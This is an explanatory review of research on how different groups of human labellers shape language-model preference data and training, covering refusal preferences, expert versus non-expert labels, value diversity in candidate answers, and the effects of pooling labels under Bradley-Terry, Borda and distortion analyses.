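|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying very briefly | +44 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset focused on safety | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |

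These labellers were reacting to refusals of different things. On LMArena, the pairs with the strongest refusal feature included requests for sexual or violent fiction, in which one model declined and the other wrote the story. PRISM's refusals were often about abortion, religion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its participants marked down a model for refusing to express an opinion on a controversial topic (−14), but also for asserting a definite one (−8). They seem to have wanted the model to discuss the subject without taking sides. HH-RLHF's labellers preferred refusals of violent and illegal requests, but elsewhere they marked answers down 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question.

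On LMArena, answers that avoided sexual content lost 14 points. The effect didn't change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so visitors weren't only voting against refusals. The researchers consider many of these votes unsafe to train on, and they also tested what happens when a developer reverses some of them. The votes are less surprising given that visitors vote anonymously and that someone who asks for an erotic story presumably wants one.

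### Experts and non-experts

Nearly all the labels discussed so far come from non-experts, so the differences between them can't be due to expertise. To test whether experts and non-experts choose differently, both groups need to judge the same pairs of answers. In MultiPref, another public dataset, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed 10,000 of these pairs. They began with a list of 40 traits, such as "is more polite" or "is more verbose", and had an AI model mark which answer in each pair showed more of each trait. They then measured how closely these marks matched the labellers' choices:

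$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of all pairs in which the two answers differ in the trait, and $a$ is the share of those pairs in which the labeller chose the answer with more of it. Suppose one answer is politer in 40% of pairs, and people choose the politer one in 75% of those. The strength is then (2 × 0.75 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.2. A strength of 0 can mean that people don't care about the trait or that the answers rarely differ in it.

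Experts and non-experts liked the same things. The table gives the five traits on which the groups differed most. Each human group has two figures because the team split the group's labels into two sets.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
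| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

The figures for verbosity mean that experts chose the longer answer roughly 66% of the time and non-experts roughly 69%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb than experts do, and that the AI judge may rely on them most. If experts called more ties, their figures would also be lower, because a tie doesn't count towards relevance.

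Two groups of non-experts can differ more than this. Politeness has a strength of 0.15 in PRISM and 0.01 on LMArena. The figures are 0.13 and 0 for ethical considerations, and 0.17 and 0.03 for formal language. Each gap is about twice the largest one between experts and non-experts in MultiPref. When one answer refused more than the other, the groups also chose differently. LMArena's visitors picked the refusing answer about one time in eight, PRISM's participants one time in three, and MultiPref's labellers nearly 60% of the time.

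So where the labels came from seems to matter more than whether the labellers were experts, at least for style and tone. This may not hold for accuracy, since experts' main advantage should be in spotting errors, and neither study is a good test of that. Movva and colleagues removed the questions that have correct answers. Findeis and colleagues included factual correctness among their traits, but in a sample of 101 pairs, their AI annotator agreed with human judgements about which answer was more correct only 64% of the time.

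### Preferences that the candidate answers hide

Labellers can express a preference only if the candidate answers differ in the relevant way. If every answer in a dataset is secular, for example, the labels can't show whether anyone wanted a religious one. Movva and colleagues call the differences between a dataset's paired answers its measurable preferences, and the differences that predict labellers' choices its expressed preferences.

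Bold and italic text is a simple example. In the data that Findeis and colleagues analysed, when two answers differed in how much of it they used, PRISM's participants chose the one with more about two-thirds of the time, and LMArena's visitors about 56% of the time. Yet the preference's strength is only 0.01 in PRISM, compared with 0.08 on LMArena, because paired answers differed in this way in 2% of PRISM's comparisons and 60% of LMArena's. PRISM's 50-word limit probably explains why so few of its answers differed.

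The same problem affects values. PRISM and Community Alignment used the same wording to ask people to start conversations guided by their values. But Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or suggested something practical. They attribute this to how the two teams produced the answers, since only Community Alignment's team asked for answers that reflected diverse values.

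The team that built Community Alignment first ran a survey to see how much variety people want. As *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to each country's population. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as a request for a funny wedding toast or for help with talking to one's mother, and chose one of four answers to each. In most of these sets, three of the answers varied along one of two value dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

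- **Traditional or secular-rational:** an emphasis on religion, family and authority, or on reason and individual choice.
- **Survival or self-expression:** an emphasis on economic and physical security, or on autonomy, diversity and participation.

Of the four answers, two leaned in opposite directions, one was balanced, and one was the default response from the model Llama-3.3-70B. On the first dimension, a secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. Someone who made one secular-rational choice, one balanced choice and two traditional ones would average 0.375. The second dimension worked the same way, with self-expression scoring 1.

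People within each country varied widely on both dimensions, but the five countries were similar to one another. This was unexpected because countries are known to differ on these dimensions. The team suspects that the similarity comes from the everyday prompts. The original survey covers topics such as God, abortion and national pride, on which countries may differ more than they do on travel tips.

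The team then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o place their answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores were secular-rational and leaned towards self-expression. They matched only 41% of the human scores. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% is the share of participants who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions, not the share who would like the models' answers. It excludes cases where a participant chose Llama's default answer, because that answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values and would have given those values two options out of four. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25%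 expected from random picking. With those choices included, the scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned towards survival values. The survey is therefore good evidence that models' answers cover a narrow range, but weaker evidence that most people are unhappy with them.

A narrow range does limit what training can achieve. To measure this, the team took PRISM's prompts and replaced the human labellers with GPT-4o, which always chose the answer closest to one given value, such as traditional. It labelled three sets of candidates for the same prompts:

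1. Four answers drawn independently from Llama-3.3-70B.
2. PRISM's original answers from 21 models.
3. Four answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together, with an instruction to represent diverse values.

The team trained models on each set using several methods, including DPO, and checked how often a tuned model's answers expressed the value more than the original model's did. With the first two sets, this happened only about half the time, as expected by chance. With the third, it happened about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o was both the labeller and the judge, which may have inflated the exact percentages, but this was true for all three sets. With the instruction, the share of answer sets with at least one answer that leaned towards survival values also rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction didn't name any particular value.

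A community with firm traditional values could therefore label thousands of ordinary pairs of answers and barely change a model. Both answers in each pair would lean against those values, so its members would choose based on length, tone or accuracy instead.

### When a label looks like a value

When a model is asked for answers that reflect diverse values, some of them bring in a value nobody asked about. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the labellers described themselves as centre or left-leaning.

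The answer pairs suggest a better explanation. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one answer recommended a classic black tuxedo, and the other said that sustainability should come first and suggested renting or thrift shopping. When a beginner wanted to build a website, the rejected answer opened with the site's environmental impact and the need for a host powered by renewable energy. The labellers probably preferred the other answer because it dealt with the question. They also disliked spiritual or cultural reflections in place of practical details, which lost 25 points.

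Training could still turn this into something that resembles a value. A reward model trained on many comparisons in which answers about sustainability lose may learn to score them lower everywhere, including when a user asks how to cut a household's energy use. Movva and colleagues recommend that developers look for such patterns before training and collect additional answers that break the association. In this case, developers would collect pairs in which sustainability is relevant to the prompt.

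The size of the penalty varied with the labellers' politics and country, so relevance may not account for all of it. But Community Alignment's labellers were most divided over whether an answer used paragraphs or a bulleted list, which has nothing to do with politics. On average they strongly preferred lists, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of labellers preferred paragraphs.

### Which comparisons can isolate the labellers

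Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three distributions:

$$P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{choice} \mid \text{prompt, answers})$$

Only the last term describes what people choose when they see a given pair, and even that depends on the instructions they had. Two datasets can produce opposite labels with identical labellers if either of the other terms differs. A comparison can show the effect of the labellers only if it holds the prompts and answers fixed:

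| Comparison | Prompts | Candidate answers | Labellers | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, LMArena, HH-RLHF and PRISM | Different | Different | Different | That the labels conflict, but not why |
| PRISM and Community Alignment | Different | Different | Different | That the same instruction can yield different measurable preferences |
| MultiPref's experts and non-experts | Same | Same | Different | The effect of the type of labeller |
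| The five-country survey | Same, in translation | Same, in translation | Different | The effect of country, mixed with that of language |
| PRISM's prompts with three sets of answers | Same | Different | Same AI judge | The effect of the candidate answers |

The most striking contrasts are in the first row, where the people, prompts and answers all differ. The candidate answers on Reddit are comments written by people, while those on LMArena come from chatbots, some of which refuse requests. When the prompts and answers stay fixed, the differences between groups are smaller. Experts and non-experts differed by a few percentage points, and people in five countries had similar spreads of values. In the same survey, however, Americans chose the default answer much more often than Indians did (61% versus 35%). Translation could explain some of that gap, though half of the Indian participants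 read the answers in English.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the instructions. That would require the same people to judge the same pairs of answers twice, once by their own opinion and once by a developer's rubric.

None of these studies asks Reddit voters, LMArena visitors and paid labellers to judge the same pairs. Such an experiment would show how much of the conflict between the datasets comes from differences between the people, but it would also take them out of their usual setting. Someone who votes for a crude story on an anonymous website might not choose it in a paid study, where the researchers can link each choice to a participant.

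## Does a model behave differently depending on which group labelled its training data?

Two groups may prefer different answers and still produce models that behave the same, because training might average the difference away or the model's existing tendencies might outweigh it. To find out, researchers have to train a separate copy of the same model on each group's labels and compare their outputs. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this for men and women, liberals and conservatives, and Black and White participants.

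### One pool of answers, rated by everyone

The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific between September 2024 and January 2025. Each participant rated five answers drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, so all the groups judged the same kind of material. On average, 3.1 people rated each answer.

All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, including one about why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid". A 7-billion-parameter model without safety filters generated the answers. The team sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, or to focus on equality. The answers therefore differed in viewpoint more than ordinary chatbot answers do.

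Participants rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and gave 27,375 ratings in all. The survey defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or attacks on a cultural, racial or gender group. It defined emotional awareness as correctly identifying the user's emotions and taking them into account.

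The team then used a regression to estimate how each characteristic of the participants affected the ratings, with the others held constant. These were the clear differences:

| Quality | Group | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men | Women | 0.82 |
| Stereotypical bias | Men | Women | 0.79 |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.27 |
| Emotional awareness | Black participants | White participants | 1.44 |
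| Sensitivity and openness | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.28 |
| Sensitivity and openness | Black participants | White participants | 1.58 |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 0.59 |

Ali and colleagues describe the first row as men rating answers "18% less toxic", but 0.82 is a ratio of odds. If half of women would agree that an answer is toxic, their odds are 1 to 1. The odds for men are then 0.82 to 1, which is a probability of 45%. Similarly, if half of White participants would call an answer emotionally aware, 59% of Black participants would. (The paper's abstract also says that conservatives rated emotional awareness 27.9% higher than liberals did. In the regression tables, 27.9% is the figure for sensitivity, and the one for emotional awareness is 27.1%.)

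The regression tested 70 such differences. Seven had a p-value of about 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so most of the seven are probably real. Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

### Training on one group's ratings

For each comparison, the team took an equal number of ratings from the two groups and turned them into preference pairs, with the better-rated answer as the preferred one. For each of seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, they used DPO to train a separate copy on each group's pairs. GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. The figures below combine results from all seven models.

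| Comparison | Quality rated and tested | Difference in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

A difference of 0.049 means that about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Models trained on all participants' ratings scored only 0.083 higher than untuned models, so the gap between models trained on liberals' ratings and those trained on conservatives' was more than half as large as that gain. For toxicity, training on everyone's ratings lowered the score by 0.242, and the gap between models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's was about a seventh of that. These comparisons are rough because the models trained on one group had fewer ratings.

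Ali and colleagues also checked whether models trained on different groups' ratings of one quality differed in the other. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's (p = 0.86). Models trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness didn't differ significantly in toxicity either (p = 0.50 for the political comparison and 0.88 for the ethnic one).

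Training a model on ratings of one quality also changed the other. Models trained only on emotional awareness ratings became about 0.146 less toxic than untuned models, and models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 0.068 in emotional awareness. Which group gave the ratings had no detectable effect on the quality the model wasn't trained on, though a high p-value doesn't rule out a small difference.

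### Why lenient ratings may teach a model less

Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it.

A likely explanation is that a preference pair records only which of two answers was rated higher, and lenient raters give more answers the same rating. Suppose a strict rater gives four answers to the same prompt 4, 3, 2 and 1. The ratings all differ, so they make six pairs. A more lenient rater sees the same differences but adds three points to each rating. The scale stops at 5, so the ratings become 5, 5, 5 and 4. Ties don't make pairs, so only three pairs remain, and the worst answer loses in each. Training on these pairs would steer the model away from the worst answer but wouldn't teach it which of the others is best.

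If leniency only added a point to each rating and nobody reached the top of the scale, the answers would stay in the same order and training would be unaffected. The leniency explanation therefore depends on how many ratings ended up tied. It also fits the toxicity result, because men were less likely than women to call an answer toxic and may have separated mild answers from harsh ones less often. Ali and colleagues offer the more general explanation that the groups evaluate harm and emotional quality differently.

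But the cause could also be the AI judge. If GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more as liberal participants do, a model that had learned exactly what conservatives meant by the term would get a lower score, even if conservatives preferred its answers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the participants never rated the tuned models. Each group would need to judge the answers of both models.

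Training on liberals' labels made models more emotionally aware, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. This doesn't show that liberals are better judges of emotional awareness, or that developers should prefer their labels.

### Choices that mattered as much as the labellers

The team also varied how it processed the ratings, and some of these choices affected toxicity more than the labellers' gender did. One experiment tested five ways of combining different people's ratings of the same answer. The table compares the resulting models with untuned ones. Label counts are from before the labels were converted into pairs.

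| Method | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. But keeping every rating also gave the model three times as many labels. Requiring unanimity left very few, because people disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that this method yields fewer examples. The weak result for unanimous ratings may therefore come from the shortage of data rather than the loss of minority opinions.

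The three middle rows make a fairer comparison, because each method produces one label per answer. Averaging did much better than a majority vote, and nearly as well as keeping every rating. A majority vote among three people on a five-point scale often has no winner. If they rate an answer 1, 3 and 5, the ratings tie, and the team broke such ties at random. A majority vote then amounts to picking one person's rating, which may be why those two methods had such similar results. The average of 1, 3 and 5 is 3, which reflects all three opinions. The experiment supports using all the ratings, but it is weaker evidence about majority votes among larger groups, where ties are rarer.

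Toxicity also fell more when the rating scale had more points, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The team made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings. The two-point version dropped all the neutral ratings, which left less data, and it produced more ties because "agree" and "strongly agree" became the same rating. People given a two-point scale might have answered differently.

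The training method also had a large effect. The team compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt against one another. With the same amount of data about both qualities, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. That gap is about four times the gap between women's and men's labels.

These results complicate comparisons between two communities' datasets. If one community gave ratings and the other voted yes or no, or if only one dataset kept the disagreements between labellers, that difference could change the resulting models more than any of the group effects on toxicity did.

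### How far the group result can be trusted

The members of each group didn't agree closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, with women and men both at 0.38. The paper doesn't give these figures for emotional awareness, the quality it used to compare political and ethnic groups. A model trained on conservatives' labels therefore learned from people who often disagreed, and its behaviour doesn't represent a shared conservative view.

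Disagreement within a group also adds noise to the pairs. Each person rated only five of the 1,761 answers, so two answers to the same prompt would usually have had different raters. If a generous person gives a weak answer a 4 and a strict person gives a better answer a 3, the weak answer becomes the preferred one. This noise tends to hide differences between groups, so the true effects could be larger than the measured ones.

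Some of the groups were small. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the 208 conservatives at most 1,040. Each participant also rated a random selection of answers, so two groups with equal numbers of ratings may not have rated the same answers. Some of the difference between two models could therefore come from which answers their labellers saw.

Two human experts checked the AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, on only 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time on average. Judge errors that affect both groups' models equally would cancel out, but a slight bias towards the phrasing that one group preferred could produce the measured gaps, which are only 3 to 5 points.

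The models also differ from commercial chatbots. The team chose versions without safety filters, which give more toxic answers to begin with, so a chatbot that already avoids such answers might change less. Two of the seven models scored 24% to 25% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. Because every prompt was about gender, the experiment can't show whether these groups' labels would have different effects on medical advice or cooking.

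The differences are still unlikely to be pure chance, because all three comparisons were significant when the team combined the seven models. *BA-DPO* (2026), which develops a correction for biases towards particular attributes of answers, adds evidence that training passes on labellers' biases. It reports that standard DPO picked up the bias in every setting and in every model tested, up to 8 billion parameters. A group's labels can therefore change the quality that the group judged, though in Ali and colleagues' experiment the change was modest and depended on how they processed the ratings.

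### Do labellers pass on traits they weren't asked about?

A model trained on Chilean labellers' choices between answers about recipes and travel might also move towards Chilean opinion on religion or climate policy. Nobody would have asked for this shift, and a developer who read the training data would have no reason to expect it. Ali and colleagues' check for carry-over doesn't show whether this happens, because it covered only one other quality of answers about gender.

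A student project at Stanford tested the idea with PRISM. It took about 600 preference pairs from participants in each of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. The project used only conversations in which participants could choose any topic, not those about values or controversial subjects. The students used DPO to train a separate copy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on each country's pairs. They then examined the models' writing style and answers to survey questions.

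The work was reported informally in three posts to an online forum, whose automated filter rejected them all for relying too heavily on AI-generated text. Its results should be treated more cautiously than those of a reviewed paper, but the null result is worth examining because few people have tested this question with human labels.

The students compared the style of texts the American and British models wrote for 30 everyday prompts. The models differed reliably on three of 22 measures. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. All three differences were less than 0.3 standard deviations, and about one of the 22 measures would appear to differ reliably by chance.

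A classifier trained to guess from these measures which model had written a text was right 52.67% of the time (± 9.57 points). Always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time, because the American model had written 150 of the 290 texts. Any differences were too slight for the classifier to identify the labellers' country.

The test of opinions used 2,556 multiple-choice questions from international surveys. For each question, the students compared the probability that a model gave each option with the share of people in a country who chose it. A similarity of 1 would mean a perfect match. All four models had a similarity of about 0.74 with American and British opinion, and 0.70 to 0.72 with Chilean and Mexican opinion.

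The students then calculated how much better each model matched its own country than the average of the other three:

| Labellers' country | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Chile | −0.033 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |

None of these figures was reliably different from zero. Their signs are also what one would expect if the labels had no effect, because every model was closer to American and British opinion. This makes the American and British models appear to favour their own countries and the other two appear not to.

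Comparing different models on the same country's opinions is more informative. The British-trained model matched Chilean opinion better than the Chilean-trained model did, by a tiny margin of 0.0024. Transfer would produce the opposite result.

The three write-ups give the same main figures but sometimes interpret them differently. Two call the classifier's accuracy statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with an uncertainty of nearly ten points. The third describes it as barely above chance. One write-up says that the datasets were balanced, at about 600 pairs per country, but later suggests that smaller samples from Chile and Mexico may explain those models' poor results. Another says that requiring a gap of at least two points between ratings ensured strong preferences, but on PRISM's 100-point scale a two-point gap can reflect almost no preference.

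The design also makes both the positive and the negative findings hard to interpret. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the four datasets differed in subject matter as well as in labellers. The students trained only one model per country, and two models trained on the same labels with different random settings might also differ in how many colons they use. The project found no transfer of national opinions, but 600 pairs may have been too few to change what the model had learned in pretraining, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

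### Stronger tests

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a more direct way to look for national opinions. It trains reward models on the labels of PRISM participants from particular countries. It then gives each model a survey question as the prompt, with the possible responses as candidate answers, and checks whether the model's scores rank the responses as people in that country did. But a match could come from PRISM's conversations about controversial subjects. A test of unintended transfer would have to leave those conversations out, as the student project tried to do.

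A model's opinions can change when its training data express opinions. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) used DPO with English-language party manifestos to move two multilingual models to the left or right. The models' opinions stayed almost the same across languages, so training in English had also changed their answers in other languages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which uses different groups' majority answers to US opinion surveys, found that training can amplify an imbalance of opinions in the data. In both studies, the training text contained the opinions, so this is less surprising than a change in answers about religion after training on recipes would be.

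The second study also found that a student model could pick up another model's value preferences by learning only from that model's work on ordinary tasks. Preference labels carry far less information than written answers, but they can apparently pass on traits too. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI judge's choices alone could pass on a trait unrelated to the answers it judged, though the effect was clearer for some traits than for others.

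Human labellers may not have the same effect, because an AI judge can apply one slight bias consistently to thousands of pairs, while people from one country disagree with each other and choose for many different reasons. Only one study discussed here tested whether human labellers pass on opinions unrelated to what they judged. It did not find that they do, but it used a very small model and very little data. A convincing test would give every group the same prompts and answers, train several models per group, and include enough labels to detect a small effect.

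## What is lost when labels are pooled without a record of who gave them?

If nobody records which community a preference label came from, a developer has little choice but to pool it with all the others. The result is often not a fair compromise between the communities, though it can look like one because every label still counts.

### One score for two groups

Suppose many people compare the same two answers to a prompt. Group A gives 70% of the labels and picks answer 1 nine times in ten. Group B gives the other 30% and picks answer 1 one time in ten. The share of all labels that favour answer 1 is

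$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

If $p$ is the share that favours answer 1, the Bradley-Terry model puts answer 1's score above answer 2's by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

| Training labels | Share for answer 1 | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| Group B only | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Both groups, 70% from A | 0.66 | +0.66 |
| Both groups, 30% from A | 0.34 | −0.66 |

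(It's a coincidence that the pooled share and the pooled gap are both 0.66.)

The pooled gap indicates a mild preference for answer 1, although both groups have strong views. The same labels would come from a single community whose members each pick answer 1 66% of the time, or from a population in which 66% of people always pick it and 34% never do. The reward model would be identical in all three cases. No method can distinguish them using these labels alone, and collecting more wouldn't help, because the share favouring answer 1 would still be 66%.

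Even a small score gap can strongly favour one answer. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a score gap multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 0.66, that factor is about 760, so a model that started out giving both answers equally often would end up giving answer 1 99.9% of the time. Training may stop short of the exact solution, but it moves the model towards it. Group B, which gave almost a third of the labels, would hardly ever see the answer it prefers.

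If the developer had recruited 30% of the labellers from group A and 70% from group B, the model would nearly always give answer 2, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

Even a very small record would expose the split. Suppose each person labels two pairs of this sort, and the dataset links their two labels. With groups A and B, 82% of people would choose the same way both times, compared with only 55% in the single mildly favourable community. The links would show that people disagree, though not who belongs to which group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous labels can't reveal the average of different groups' scores. It also finds that linking each label to one other label from the same person is enough to partly correct DPO.

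### Pooled training as a voting rule

With more than two answers, pooling can also change which one comes first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions they followed. The paper proves that a reward model trained on labels with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats one of the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

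The Borda count is an old voting rule. Suppose 100 labellers compare three answers, X, Y and Z. Sixty of them rank X over Y over Z, and forty rank Y over Z over X. If everyone judges every pair, these are the results:

| Pair | Labels for the first answer | Labels for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60 | 40 |
| X against Z | 60 | 40 |
| Y against Z | 100 | 0 |

X has 120 wins, Y has 140 and Z has 40, so Y ranks first even though 60 of the 100 people prefer X to Y. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these labels gives Y a score of 1.55, X 1.24 and Z 0. These scores imply that 42% of people would choose X over Y, but 60% did. No set of three scores can reproduce all three pairwise results, and the best overall fit reverses the result between X and Y.

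A developer might reasonably prefer Y, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank X last. But with pooled labels, the loss function determines the winner without the developer making that decision. Usually nobody notices, because most datasets have only one label for each pair.

The winner also depends on answers that hardly anyone wants. Z is nobody's first choice, yet without it X would win by 60 to 40. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups and three possible answers, raising the third answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO ranks higher, even with unlimited labels. In another of their examples, one group wants long summaries, one wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO then ranks medium summaries highest, although either long or short ones would satisfy people more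 on average.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four responses as candidate answers and estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third response first, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average score. Moderately changing how often each response appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner. This example uses one selected question, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

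Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three answers, the 60 people who prefer X could pretend to rank Z above Y. X would then come first with 120 wins, ahead of Z with 100 and Y with 80. A developer who sees only pooled labels can't tell that one bloc of labellers produced this result.

### When the strength of a preference matters

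Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the reward model learns to give this information a low score. This saves the well-off students a little reading, but poorer students may not learn about aid that could help them afford college.

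If 80 students each lost 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 each gained 10, including it would add 120 points overall but lose the vote 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labels have hidden context, no method can always work out from comparisons which answer has the highest average benefit.

Pooling is harmless in some cases. If the differences between people act like random noise, with the same distribution for every answer, pooled training has been shown to generally rank answers by their average benefit. Pooling causes problems when a group differs systematically from others about particular answers.

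In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how large the loss can be. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any permitted model could achieve to the average benefit of the trained model. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get on average half the benefit they could have had.

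Their result holds under particular conditions. Each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by their own Bradley-Terry model, so they pick an answer worth $u$ over one worth $v$ with probability $\sigma(c(u - v))$. The number $c$ measures how consistently people pick the answer they value more, and it is the same for everyone. Each labeller gives one comparison, and the developer has no record of who they are. Under these conditions, even with unlimited labels, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

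$$\frac{c}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-c}}{1 - e^{-c}}$$

when there are many possible answers.

Very different populations can produce identical labels. In one example with $c = 5$, 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When people compare the special answer with another, the minority picks it 99.3% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, so together they pick it almost exactly half the time. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the labels look like coin tosses and don't show that one answer is special. Yet its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for every other answer. A developer who picks at random among many answers will probably miss the special one and get an average value 2.5 times lower.

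Here, a record of which group gave each label would solve the problem. The minority's labels would show a score gap of +5 and the majority's a gap of −0.5. The weighted average is +0.6 in favour of the special answer. This works only because $c$ is the same for everyone. If one group chose more carefully than the other, its preferences would look stronger than they are.

The table shows how the limits grow with $c$. The last column applies when training can move the model any distance from the original.

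| $c$ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit on distortion for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion is worse when people choose more consistently, because occasionally choosing the answer they value less reveals that a preference is weak. Someone who always picks the answer they value more gives the same label whether they value it slightly more or much more.

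In practice, a penalty keeps the tuned model close to the original. Gölz and colleagues show that, with this penalty, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in $c$, which is far worse than the table suggests. This can happen if labellers mostly compared answers that the model rarely gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but is less accurate on the answers the model is likely to give.

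Part of this loss comes from the training method rather than the missing record. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, aims to produce a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time in direct comparisons with those of any other permitted model. In the example with X, Y and Z, it would choose X, which beats both others. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, however the developer samples the pairs and with the penalty in place.

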